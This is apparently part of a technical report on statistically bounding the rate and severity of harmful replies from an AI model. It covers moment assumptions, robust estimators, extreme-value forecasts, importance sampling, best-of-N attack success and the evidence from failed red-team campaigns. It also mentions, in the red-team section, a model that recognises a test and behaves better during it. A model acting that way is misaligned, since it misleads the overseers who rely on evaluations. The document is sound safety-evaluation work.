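A developer who can't justify a cap might still be able to limit a moment of severity. If Y is the severity of a random response, the moment of order k is the average of Y^k. Taking its k-th root gives a number, s, in the same units as severity:

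s = (E[Y^k])^(1/k)

When k is 2, s is the root-mean-square severity. A limit on s allows responses of any severity, as long as the more severe ones are rare enough. For the same s, a higher k is a stronger assumption because it gives extreme responses more weight.

In the rare-event construction, a response of severity T/eta with probability eta adds T to expected harm and T^k × eta^(1 − k) to the kth moment of severity. The second amount can't exceed s^k, so T is at most s × eta^(1 − 1/k). If k is above 1, rarer responses can add less to expected harm, so the construction no longer works for every T.

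Hölder's inequality extends this to any distribution. Expected harm is the average of Y times an indicator that equals 1 when the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Applied to that product, the inequality gives

expected harm ≤ s × p^(1 − 1/k)

where p is the harm rate. A rate of 0.1% and a root-mean-square severity of 100 therefore allow an expected harm of at most 100 × √0.001, or about 3.2. The developer can establish the rate with 2,995 clean prompts at 95% confidence, but has to assume the 100.

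That 100 includes the harmless responses, which count as zeros, so the harmful ones alone could have a root-mean-square severity of about 3,200. If the developer knew instead that harmful responses had an average severity of at most 100, the limit on expected harm would be only 0.1.

The next table gives the number of clean prompts needed to show with 95% confidence that expected harm is at most 1, assuming s is at most 100. The last column gives the factor by which the number of prompts must grow to lower that limit tenfold.

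| Assumption | Clean prompts for a limit of 1 | Multiple for a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity never above 100 | 299 | 10 |
| k = 4 | about 1,390 | 22 |
| k = 2 | 29,956 | 100 |
| k = 1.5 | about 3 million | 1,000 |
| k = 1.25 | about 30 billion | 100,000 |
| k = 1.1 | about 3 × 10^22 | 100 billion |

Under the same assumption, no method can get the same bound from a clean result with fewer prompts than the table lists. If a model's harmful responses all have the same severity, as high as s allows, its expected harm equals the Hölder limit. Tested with the number of prompts in the table, that model would still produce a clean result about 5% of the time.

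The test scores can't show whether s is below 100. In the example of the one-in-a-million response, the true standard deviation of severity is about 1,000, but 99% of tests of 10,000 prompts miss the response and give a standard deviation of about 0.03. Records of past incidents could provide some evidence about severity, but little about the severity of harm from a new model that can do things its predecessors couldn't.

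Bates and colleagues suggest another assumption, a known limit on harm's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This limit doesn't cap the absolute level of harm, but it does restrict how rare harm can be. If the coefficient is at most c, at least 1 in every 1 + c² responses must be harmful, unless the model never causes harm. With c = 10, that is 1 in 101, so about 300 prompts with no harmful response would rule out harm altogether at 95% confidence. Rare catastrophes have a much larger coefficient, about 1,000 in the one-in-a-million example, so a low limit on the coefficient assumes they can't happen.

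### Estimating the average when some responses are harmful

Hölder's inequality uses only the number of harmful responses and ignores their scores. When a test finds many harmful responses, the developer may want to estimate average severity directly. If severity has a standard deviation of at most sigma, Chebyshev's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the average of n scores is within

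sigma/√(n × delta)

of expected harm. The margin shrinks as 1/√n, but high confidence is expensive because delta is not inside a logarithm. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, explain that this is essentially the best possible guarantee for the ordinary average when nothing is known beyond the standard deviation. A single extreme score can move the average a long way, and such scores may be just common enough to matter at high confidence.

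The median-of-means estimator limits the influence of any one score. The developer divides the scores at random into equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average has at least a 3/4 chance of being within two of its own standard errors of expected harm. The median can be further away only if at least half of the blocks are, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks. For 95% confidence, Lugosi and Mendelson's formula requires 24 blocks. The margin is then about

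sigma × √(32 ln(1/delta)/n)

Catoni's estimator keeps the scores together but reduces the effect of extreme ones. It does this by applying a function to each score's distance from the estimate, and the function grows only logarithmically. According to *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (2015), the estimator's margin is nearly the smallest possible when sigma is known. In large samples the margin is approximately sigma × √(2 ln(2/delta)/n).

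With a sigma of 100, these are the prompts needed for a margin of 1:

| Method | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, by Chebyshev | 200,000 | 10 million |
| Median of means | 960,000 | 2.2 million |
| Catoni | about 74,000 | about 152,000 |

At 95% confidence, the proven guarantee for the median of means is worse than Chebyshev's for the plain average, and it becomes better only above about 99.4% confidence. Catoni's estimator needs the fewest prompts at both levels, but the developer must supply sigma first. After a clean result, none of these methods is worth using, because Hölder's inequality limits expected harm to 1 with 29,956 prompts.

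A robust estimator can also understate harm. Suppose a test of 10,000 prompts includes the one-in-a-million response. The ordinary average is then about 100, but the median of means is still about 0.001 because the severe response affects only one block. Expected harm is about 1, so the median of means is much closer in absolute terms, but it is a thousand times too low. Its margin of about 98 covers the error. A developer who published the 0.001 without the margin would omit the severe response, which is the most important result in the test.

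#### When the variance is infinite

Severity is heavy-tailed when its extreme values are common enough that rare events can dominate the average. In a standard example, the probability that severity exceeds t is proportional to t^(−a) for all t above some minimum. Moments of order below a are finite, and the others are infinite. If a is 2, the worst millionth of responses accounts for 0.1% of expected harm. The share is 1% if a is 1.5 and 28% if a is 1.1. Extreme-value forecasts estimate such a tail from the largest scores in a sample, which requires assuming that the same pattern continues beyond those scores.

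When only moments of order k are finite, for some k between 1 and 2, Lugosi and Mendelson show that the best achievable error shrinks as

n^(−(k − 1)/k)

The median of means achieves this rate, and no estimator can improve on it for every such distribution. At k = 1.5, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many prompts. Much like the impossibility argument, the proof that no estimator can do better compares distributions that differ only in a rare extreme value, which the sample often doesn't contain.

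The proven constants are also large. With k = 1.5 and a typical deviation of 100, measured by the moment of order 1.5, the theorem guarantees an error below 1 at 95% confidence only with about 18 billion prompts. Under a similar assumption, Hölder's inequality gives a limit of 1 after about 3 million clean prompts. The median of means probably requires far fewer than 18 billion prompts in practice, but even 3 million is a large test. At k = 1 the exponent is zero, so assuming only that expected harm is finite gives no bound.

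### Severity as a distribution on a line

The Wasserstein bound also assumes a cap on each prompt's expected severity, even though it requires a Lipschitz constant L instead of a maximum severity. Embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the harm function h can't vary by more than 2L. If at least one prompt is harmless, no prompt has an expected severity above 2L.

If harm can be severe enough, L becomes so large that the bound is useless. Suppose one prompt is harmless and another has an expected severity of one million. L is then at least 500,000. In the earlier calculation, a distance of 0.000005 would meet the assistant's tolerance. With this L, the same distance adds at least 2.5 to the bound on expected harm.

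It is better to leave the embeddings out and treat each severity score as a point on a line. The n scores form an empirical distribution on that line, and W1 measures how far it is from the true distribution of severity. Expected harm is the average position on the line, and position is a function with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so

expected harm ≤ average score + W1(true severity distribution, observed scores)

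The dimension is now 1, however many directions the prompts vary in. Severity still has no ceiling, so the rate at which the distance shrinks depends on its moments. Fournier and Guillin prove that for any k above 1 other than 2, the average distance is at most

C × s × (n^(−1/2) + n^(−(k − 1)/k))

where C depends only on k. If k is above 2, the first term is the larger one for big samples and the distance shrinks as 1/√n, as it does with a cap. If k is between 1 and 2, the second term is larger, and the rate is the same as for estimating the mean.

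Fournier and Guillin show that the moment term is essentially unavoidable, using a distribution whose tail falls as a power of severity. Suppose the probability that severity exceeds t is t^(−1.5), for t above 1. In a test of a million prompts, there is a 37% chance that no score exceeds 10,000. When that happens, the distance is at least 0.0035, because about 1 response in 2.8 million has a severity above 20,000, and its probability would have to move at least 10,000 to reach any observed score. With a billion prompts, the same calculation gives 0.00035, a tenfold improvement for a thousand times as many prompts.

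These formulas limit the average distance, but a confidence bound has to limit the probability of a large distance. When k is between 1 and 2, the developer can use Markov's inequality, which gives a 95% limit 20 times as large as the limit on the average. At k = 1.5, offsetting that factor of 20 would take 8,000 times as many prompts. When k is above 2, Fournier and Guillin limit the probability directly, but part of their limit shrinks only as a power of n. With k = 3, when that part dominates, moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes about seven times as many prompts, compared with 2.3 times for a simple count.

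If the developer only wants to estimate expected harm, the Wasserstein distance adds little to a direct estimate of the mean. It becomes useful when the developer wants to estimate several quantities, because the same distance bounds the error in the mean of every function of severity with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. These functions include severity capped at any level and the excess above any threshold, so the developer can choose a threshold after seeing the scores. The distance doesn't help with distribution shift, because measuring how far severity in deployment is from severity in the test would require scoring responses to deployment prompts.

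### Quantiles and tail averages

A developer who can't defend any assumption about the tail can instead bound a quantile, the level that severity exceeds with only a stated probability. Insurers and banks call this value at risk. If the test has 2,995 prompts, then with 95% confidence at most 1 response in 1,000 is more severe than the worst one in the test. This bound fails only if all 2,995 responses fall outside the most severe 0.1%, which has a probability of 0.999^2995, or about 5%.

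This holds for any distribution of severity, however heavy its tail. If one unusually high score makes the limit too high to be useful, the developer can plan about 4,740 prompts and use the second-worst score. Covering all but 1 response in 100,000 with the worst score takes 299,572 prompts.

The limit provides no information about severity beyond the quantile. Adding the one-in-a-million response to a model leaves the severity threshold for the worst 1 in 1,000 responses almost unchanged, but it can multiply expected harm by a thousand. A developer who used this quantile to choose between models could pick the more dangerous one, and training a model to meet a quantile target would not reward reducing harm beyond the quantile.

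Conditional value at risk, the average severity among the worst fraction q of responses, does include the extreme tail. It is never lower than expected harm, so the impossibility argument applies to it too. The argument is stronger for this measure because an event that adds T to expected harm can add about T/q to the tail average. For the worst 1 in 1,000 responses, the one-in-a-million event adds about 1,000.

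If severity has a cap, the developer can bound the average harm of the worst fraction q of responses by dividing the limit on expected harm by q. With a cap of 100, 3,000 clean prompts limit expected harm to 0.10 and the average of the worst 1% to 10. For the worst 0.1%, the limit is 100, the same as the cap, so the test adds nothing. A test of 3,000 prompts contains only about three responses from the worst 0.1%, and a useful bound on their average requires many more.

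A compromise is to average severity between two quantiles, a measure called range value at risk. For example, a developer could report the average for responses that are among the worst 1% but not the worst 0.1%. None of those responses is more severe than the 0.1% cutoff, so the worst score among 2,995 prompts limits their average without any assumption about the tail. The measure still excludes the worst 0.1% of responses, and the developer should say so in the report.

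*On data-driven robust distortion risk measures for non-negative risks with partial information* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds the highest-risk distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the observed losses. The method covers a broad class of risk measures that includes conditional value at risk. For W1, the highest possible average of the worst fraction q of losses exceeds the observed average of that fraction by at most the distance divided by q. A distance of 0.01 can therefore add up to 1 to the average of the worst 1% and up to 10 to the average of the worst 0.1%.

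Han and colleagues get a narrower range by also assuming that the mean and a higher moment are known. An insurer with decades of claims may have good estimates of both, but the developer of a new AI model is still trying to find the mean severity, which is the expected harm.

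## Can targeted search or extrapolation reduce the number of prompts?

A count of harmful replies doesn't distinguish a prompt with a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful reply from one with no chance, if both replies were harmless. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that even OpenAI's replay of real conversations loses resolution as events become rarer. Several recent methods get more information from each prompt, or look for harm where it is more likely, so they can study rarer failures with the same number of prompts. But they need extra assumptions or support a weaker conclusion than an upper limit on the harm rate.

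### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability, h(x), to forecast how a model will behave on far more prompts than the developer tested. Let h_n be the value of h(x) that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, so a deployment of n prompts should include about one above it. With 1,000 test prompts, the tenth-highest h(x) roughly estimates h_100 and the highest roughly estimates h_1,000. The test set is too small to estimate h_100,000 directly, so the developer has to extrapolate from the test results.

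The first step is to convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln h(x))

which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity as h(x) runs from 0 to 1. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share follows a straight line at high scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Setting S equal to 1/n and converting back to a probability gives the forecast:

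ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a, and h_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n))

Suppose the fitted line puts h_100 at 1 in a million and h_1000 at 1 in 10,000. Then −ln h falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and along this line it falls by another third each time n grows tenfold. The forecast chance of harm from the most dangerous prompt is 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 16% among the assistant's 10 million monthly conversations. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly have found no harmful replies.

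The straight line is an assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws provably approaches one of three shapes, and the line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as computing power grows.

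#### How accurate were the forecasts?

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most experiments, h(x) was the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any replies. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest h(x) among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

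Across all the settings, with as few as 100 test prompts, 72% of the forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which was much better than the 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But a 95% confidence bound may be too low at most 5% of the time, so the forecasts can't replace a bound.

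In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues measured h(x) by drawing at least 100 replies to each prompt and checking them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest h(x) would exceed 50%. This version saves prompts but uses many replies. Drawing 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 replies, a third of the number needed to check the assistant's tolerance by counting. A hundred replies can't measure probabilities far below 1%, so the measured h(x) would probably have been zero for every prompt in the example above.

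The forecasts can also help direct a search. With a fixed computing budget and two models that could write test prompts, using the forecast to choose between them identified the one that would find the more dangerous prompt 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

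#### What the line leaves out

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they warn that attackers may adapt. They also warn that a forecast based on ten values depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to the assistant's 10 million would be a factor of 10,000.

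A more basic problem is that the most dangerous prompts may not follow the pattern being extrapolated. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that always leads to harm. About 99% of tests with 1,000 prompts would not include the phrase, so their forecasts would be the same as if it were harmless. Checking whether the pattern still holds at 1 in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of prompts, which is the testing the forecast was meant to avoid.

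*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the assumption true. It splits each set of training tasks into a small part and a large part, and trains the agent so that a forecast from the small part matches the agent's worst case on the large part. This might make forecasts more reliable for similar tasks, but an agent can still fail in new ways on tasks unlike those in training.

### Sampling replies from a less safe model

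Measuring a small h(x) by sampling replies one at a time is slow, but rare harmful replies matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

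To find such replies sooner, they use importance sampling, the same technique that reweights test prompts to match deployment. They draw replies from a version of the model that they have deliberately made less safe, then give each reply y the weight

w(y) = (probability of y from the real model)/(probability of y from the less safe model)

The average weight of the replies, counting harmless ones as zero, is an unbiased estimate of h(x) for the real model.

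Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the less safe version 1 time in 10, with each harmful reply 1,000 times as likely as in the real model. A sample of 500 replies from the less safe version then contains about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is (50 × 1/1,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of its value. Getting the same precision from the real model would take about 555,000 replies.

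The actual reduction is smaller because the weights vary from one reply to the next. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how unsafe to make the altered version, because the weights become erratic when that version is too far from the real model. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts in reply to ordinary questions, and it helped most where those failures were rarest.

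#### A better estimate without a better guarantee

Importance sampling relies on the less safe version giving the same kinds of harmful replies as the real model. If the real model gives a kind of harmful reply that the less safe version almost never gives, most samples will contain none of these replies and the estimate will usually be too low. The estimate is still right on average, but only because the few samples that do contain such a reply give it an enormous weight.

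For this reason, if all n sampled replies are harmless, the method can't guarantee a lower limit than direct sampling. As with reweighted prompts, the limit is then about 3/n times the largest weight. The weights average 1 over all the less safe version's replies, so the largest is at least 1, and the limit is never below the 3/n that direct sampling would give. Finding some harmful replies doesn't remove the problem, because a kind of harmful reply that the sample missed could still be as common as this limit.

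Grading errors can also distort the estimate more than usual. In the example above, a harmless reply has a weight of about 1.1. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply out of 500, that error adds 0.22 percentage points to the estimate, 22 times the true probability.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct replies per request. That sample is too small to confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, and some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. The method also needs the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. The experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

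#### From one prompt to many

To see how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Some paraphrases changed the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's chance of a harmful reply rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst paraphrase. This is direct evidence that the harm function is steep, which studies of refusals couldn't provide. If the embeddings of the two versions were 0.45 apart, like the close paraphrases in the earlier example, this pair alone would make L at least 1.

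They then split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, using 30% to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. If a share F of the evaluated prompts have an h(x) of at most t, the forecast chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F^n

For example, if 1% of evaluated prompts exceed t, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 63%. The forecasts were close to the true values, but the test was probably easy. If the split ignored which request each paraphrase came from, almost every request had paraphrases on both sides of it. The result would then show that the method can predict the effects of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the effects of new requests.

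The formula also cannot extrapolate when no evaluated prompt exceeds t, because F is then 1 and the forecast is zero for any n. But even if the roughly 2,320 evaluated prompts were independent, up to 0.13% of all prompts could exceed t. At that rate, the roughly 5,400 new prompts would almost certainly include at least one that does.

Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of replies needed, but not the number of prompts. Measuring h(x) more accurately for the tested prompts, like sampling more replies to each one, doesn't reveal a dangerous prompt outside the test. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which would otherwise rely on the probability of a hand-picked sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same suggestion for its own estimator.

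### Predicting the effect of repeated attempts

Someone who wants a harmful reply can send the same request many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability h(x), at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − h(x))^N. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the average of this probability over many requests. They assume that h(x) varies between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. For large N, the average is then approximately

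success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. Their method, SABER, estimates both parameters from a modest number of attempts per request. From 100 attempts, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

The shape of the distribution matters because repeated attempts can raise an attacker's success rate much more against one model than another. Suppose single attempts succeed 1% of the time against model A (α = 0.1, β = 9.9) and 0.5% of the time against model B (α = 1, β = 199). After 1,000 attempts per request, the attacker succeeds on about 37% of requests against A and 83% against B, because most of A's risk comes from a few vulnerable requests, while B's is spread more evenly.

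Feng and colleagues found that such reversals also occur in rankings of attack methods. Angell and colleagues saw one between models. A Llama model at first gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 replies per request, it had given harmful replies to more.

The prediction relies on the beta distribution being accurate near zero, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success from an impossible one. Under a beta distribution, the success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, so the forecast would be too high if half the requests were impossible. It could be too low if many requests had chances of success too small to show up in the first 100 attempts. The prediction also applies only to requests like those in the test and to attackers who learn nothing from a refusal.

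#### How long until the first unsafe reply?

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, avoid assuming a particular distribution by training a model to predict, from the prompt alone, how many replies it will take to get an unsafe one. They then check the predictions on a separate set of prompts and lower them until at most a chosen share, such as 10%, are too high. Many of these prompts never produce an unsafe reply within the budget. The researchers set the maximum number of replies for each prompt before sampling, which lets them correct for prompts they stopped before an unsafe reply appeared.

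The guarantee holds for any language model, however inaccurate the original predictions are, as long as the prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as future prompts. Replies to the same prompt can depend on one another, so the method could cover a conversation in which an attacker adjusts to each refusal, but the set of prompts would then have to include attackers like those in deployment.

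The guarantee is too coarse to bound rare harm. It covers only a share of prompts, which shrinks after allowing for sampling error. With 3,000 prompts and 95% confidence, a 90% target becomes a guarantee of at most 82%. The allowance shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, like the margin in Hoeffding's inequality. Reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 200 billion prompts. The method is better suited to deciding which prompts need extra checks.

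### Proving that a harmful reply is possible

The search by Nazeri and colleagues gives a bound that doesn't depend on random sampling. Like BEAVER, it explores the tree of possible replies to a prompt by repeatedly extending a partial reply. It prioritizes partial replies that are more probable and that produce internal activity in the model more like its activity during known harmful replies. Whenever a branch becomes harmful, the search adds its probability to a running total.

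The total can't exceed h(x), because it adds up the probabilities of distinct harmful replies and leaves out any that the search hasn't reached. A poor guide finds fewer harmful replies and gives a lower total, but that total is still a valid lower bound on h(x).

For one request to Llama 3.2 3B, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens proved that the chance of a harmful reply was at least 4 in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies and gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2%. For a different request to Phi-4, the search proved a chance of at least 3 in 100 trillion. If that were the true chance and all 10 million of the assistant's monthly conversations consisted of that request, a harmful reply would occur about once in 270,000 years.

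A lower limit on the probability of harm can show that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe. A search that finds no harmful replies gives a lower limit of zero, which is correct for every model, including one that is harmful in half of its replies. Longer searches can only raise the limit. To show that a prompt is safe, the developer would have to account for nearly all the probability in the tree and find almost none of it harmful. BEAVER does this, but its tests used much shorter replies than the 128 tokens that these searches allowed.

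The proof also depends on the definition of harm. In three of the four experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any word from a short list, so the limit applies to how often those words appear. A reply could include one of them without helping anyone do harm. The limit also applies to only one prompt. If that exact prompt made up 1 in a million conversations, a limit of 4 in 10 million would establish a harm rate of only 4 in 10 trillion.

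Nazeri and colleagues object that the methods of Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues provide estimates without guarantees. The objection holds for upper limits, but importance sampling gives a lower limit with a stated confidence, because its estimate is never negative and is right on average. As with severity scores, Markov's inequality makes a twentieth of the estimate a lower limit at 95% confidence, if the grader makes no mistakes.

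### What a failed attack is worth

Red teams usually search for harmful prompts instead of sampling prompts. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss failures caused by kinds of prompts it doesn't try. Finding a failure proves that it exists, but the significance of finding none depends on how good the search is.

Kaur measures this with a quantity she calls per-trial discrimination. For an adaptive red team, one trial is a whole campaign. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), and the evidence it provides, in bits, is

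|log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

If red-team campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, each failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. That is 3.17 bits of evidence, where one bit halves the odds. A 50% initial probability that the model is unsafe falls to 10% after one failed campaign and to about 1.2% after two. With a fixed list of prompts, a developer would need roughly 4,400 clean results to get the same 3.17 bits when comparing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with half that rate.

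The 90% success rate against unsafe models matters only in comparison with the 10% rate against acceptable ones. If campaigns succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures would provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failure provides when the rates are 90% and 10%. If both rates were 90%, a failure would provide no evidence. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a red team's failures informative, although evaluators usually report attack success.

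#### The need for a reference model

Kaur's rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure its own. To measure q₁, the red team has to attack a reference model the developer knows is unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model the developer knows is acceptable.

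The measurements also need many campaigns. Suppose the red team succeeds in 9 of 10 campaigns against the unsafe reference and 1 of 10 against the acceptable one. The exact limits, each at 95% confidence, allow q₁ to be as low as 61% and q₀ as high as 39%. At those values, a failed campaign against the new model provides only 0.62 bits of evidence. If the red team instead succeeds in 90 of 100 campaigns and 10 of 100, a failed campaign provides at least 2.35 bits, but the developer must run 200 campaigns before testing the new model.

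The reference model also has to resemble the new one. A red team may easily break a model deliberately made unsafe but fail against one that is unsafe in a subtler way. Kaur adds that if the new model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, the q₁ measured on the reference is too high, and the failed campaigns are weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

Even with a perfect reference, the result compares only two possibilities. After three failed campaigns, the odds that campaigns against the model succeed 90% of the time fall by a factor of 729. But if campaigns succeeded 20% of the time, three in a row would still fail about half the time. After three failures, the exact upper limit on the success rate is 63%. The comparison can rule out a badly unsafe model with few campaigns, but it doesn't bound how often the public will receive harmful replies.

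### Guarantee, assumption and cost

| Method | Result | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | Upper limit on the harm rate | Prompts are independent draws from real use | 299,572 clean prompts for a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
| Extreme-value forecast | Estimate of the highest h(x) in a larger deployment | The scores of the worst prompts follow a straight line | Hundreds or thousands of prompts, with h(x) measured for each |
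| Importance sampling | Estimate of h(x) for each prompt | The less safe version gives the same kinds of harmful replies | About 500 to 1,000 replies per prompt, and the model's weights |
| SABER | Estimate of success after many attempts | h(x) follows a beta distribution | About 100 attempts per request |
| Calibrated waiting time | Lower limit on the number of replies before an unsafe one, for most prompts | Prompts are independent draws from real use | Thousands of prompts, with several replies to each |
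| Guided search | Proven lower limit on h(x) for one prompt | The harm classifier is correct | 1,000 tokens per prompt in the experiments, and access to the model's internals |
| Failed campaigns | Lower odds that the model is unsafe | The reference models resemble the new one | Many campaigns against reference models, then a few against the new one |

Of the methods in the table, only the count gives an upper limit on the harm rate, which the developer needs to show that the assistant meets its tolerance. The other methods can save the developer from running the full count on a model that would fail it. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts from real use, and 30 of them have a 1% chance of a harmful reply while the rest have none. The harm rate in this sample is 1 in 10,000, ten times the tolerance. With one reply to each prompt, the test would find no harmful replies 74% of the time.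 Importance sampling would probably reveal the 30 vulnerable prompts, and the developer could fix the model before running the full count of 300,000 prompts.

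## How is a sample size worked out for a release decision?

The count of about 300,000 clean prompts is for a single population containing all of the assistant's traffic. A developer who tests ordinary use with replayed conversations and misuse with red-team attacks has two samples and has to divide the tolerance between them.

### The basic calculation

The tolerance is 100 harmful conversations in 10 million, or 1 in 100,000. Suppose 99.9% of conversations are ordinary and 0.1% are attempts at misuse. The developer allows each kind of traffic half of the tolerance, which is 5 harmful conversations per million conversations of both kinds combined. It also splits the 5% chance of error equally between the two tests, so delta is 0.025 for each. The chance that at least one of the two limits fails is then at most 5%.

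Let w be a group's share of traffic and b its allowance. The harm rate within the group can be at most b/w, and the formula for a clean result gives

n = ln(delta)/ln(1 − b/w)

For misuse, b/w is 0.000005/0.001, or 0.5%, and n is 736. For ordinary traffic, b/w is just over 5 in a million, and n is about 737,000. Misuse needs about a thousandth as many prompts because it makes up a thousandth of the traffic.

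The equal split is simple, but giving ordinary traffic 90% of the tolerance and a delta of 0.045 is cheaper overall as long as writing an attack costs less than about 86 times as much as replaying a conversation. Ordinary traffic then needs about 344,000 prompts and misuse about 5,300.

A developer who will release the model only if both tests are clean doesn't need to split anything. With about 299,300 ordinary conversations and 300 attacks, the prompts are in proportion to each group's share of traffic, so the chance of two clean results depends almost entirely on the total harm rate. That chance is at most 5% for any model above the tolerance. But this rule gives no tighter limit than 1% on the harm rate in misuse, and it gives no answer if either test finds a harm. The calculations below keep the equal split because it gives each group its own limit.

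### Similar prompts and missed harms

If the attacks come in families of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.9 and the required sample rises from 736 attacks to about 1,400. A random sample of ordinary conversations needs little correction if the assistant has many users.

The scorer also makes mistakes. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of harmful replies it catches, and a its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless replies it flags. If the true harm rate is p, then

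flagged rate = s × p + a × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

p = (flagged rate − a)/(s − a)

For a clean result, the developer can leave a out. The chance that the scorer flags none of n independent replies is

(1 − s × p − a × (1 − p))^n ≤ (1 − s × p)^n

so the upper limit on p is at most the usual limit divided by s, and the number of prompts grows by a factor of about 1/s. With a scorer that catches 90% of harms, the misuse test needs 736 × 1.9/0.9, or about 1,550 attacks, and the ordinary test needs about 819,000 conversations.

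Multiplying by the design effect is cautious after a clean result, because under the beta-binomial model about 1,170 attacks are enough for the same limit. If the developer can't justify any value for the correlation, the safe choice is 818 separate families, or 8,180 prompts at ten per family.

#### False alarms

The inequality holds for any false-alarm rate, so false alarms can't make the limit calculated from a clean result too low. But they can make a clean result very unlikely. If the scorer flags 1% of harmless replies, even a perfectly safe model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 1,550 attacks without a flag.

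One remedy is to allow for the expected false alarms. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a tolerated failure rate t into a tolerated flagged rate of a + (s − a) × t, where a is the share of harmless replies the scorer flags and s is the share of harmful ones. They then lower this threshold to allow for sampling error in the test and in the estimates of s and a, which come from a smaller set of human-labelled replies. For the misuse test, with a at 1%, the flagged rate is 1.0% for a harmless model and 1.4% for one at the limit. By their formula, telling these apart takes at least 1,900 human-labelled harmless replies, even with unlimited automatically scored attacks. A harmless model would then pass only half of the time.

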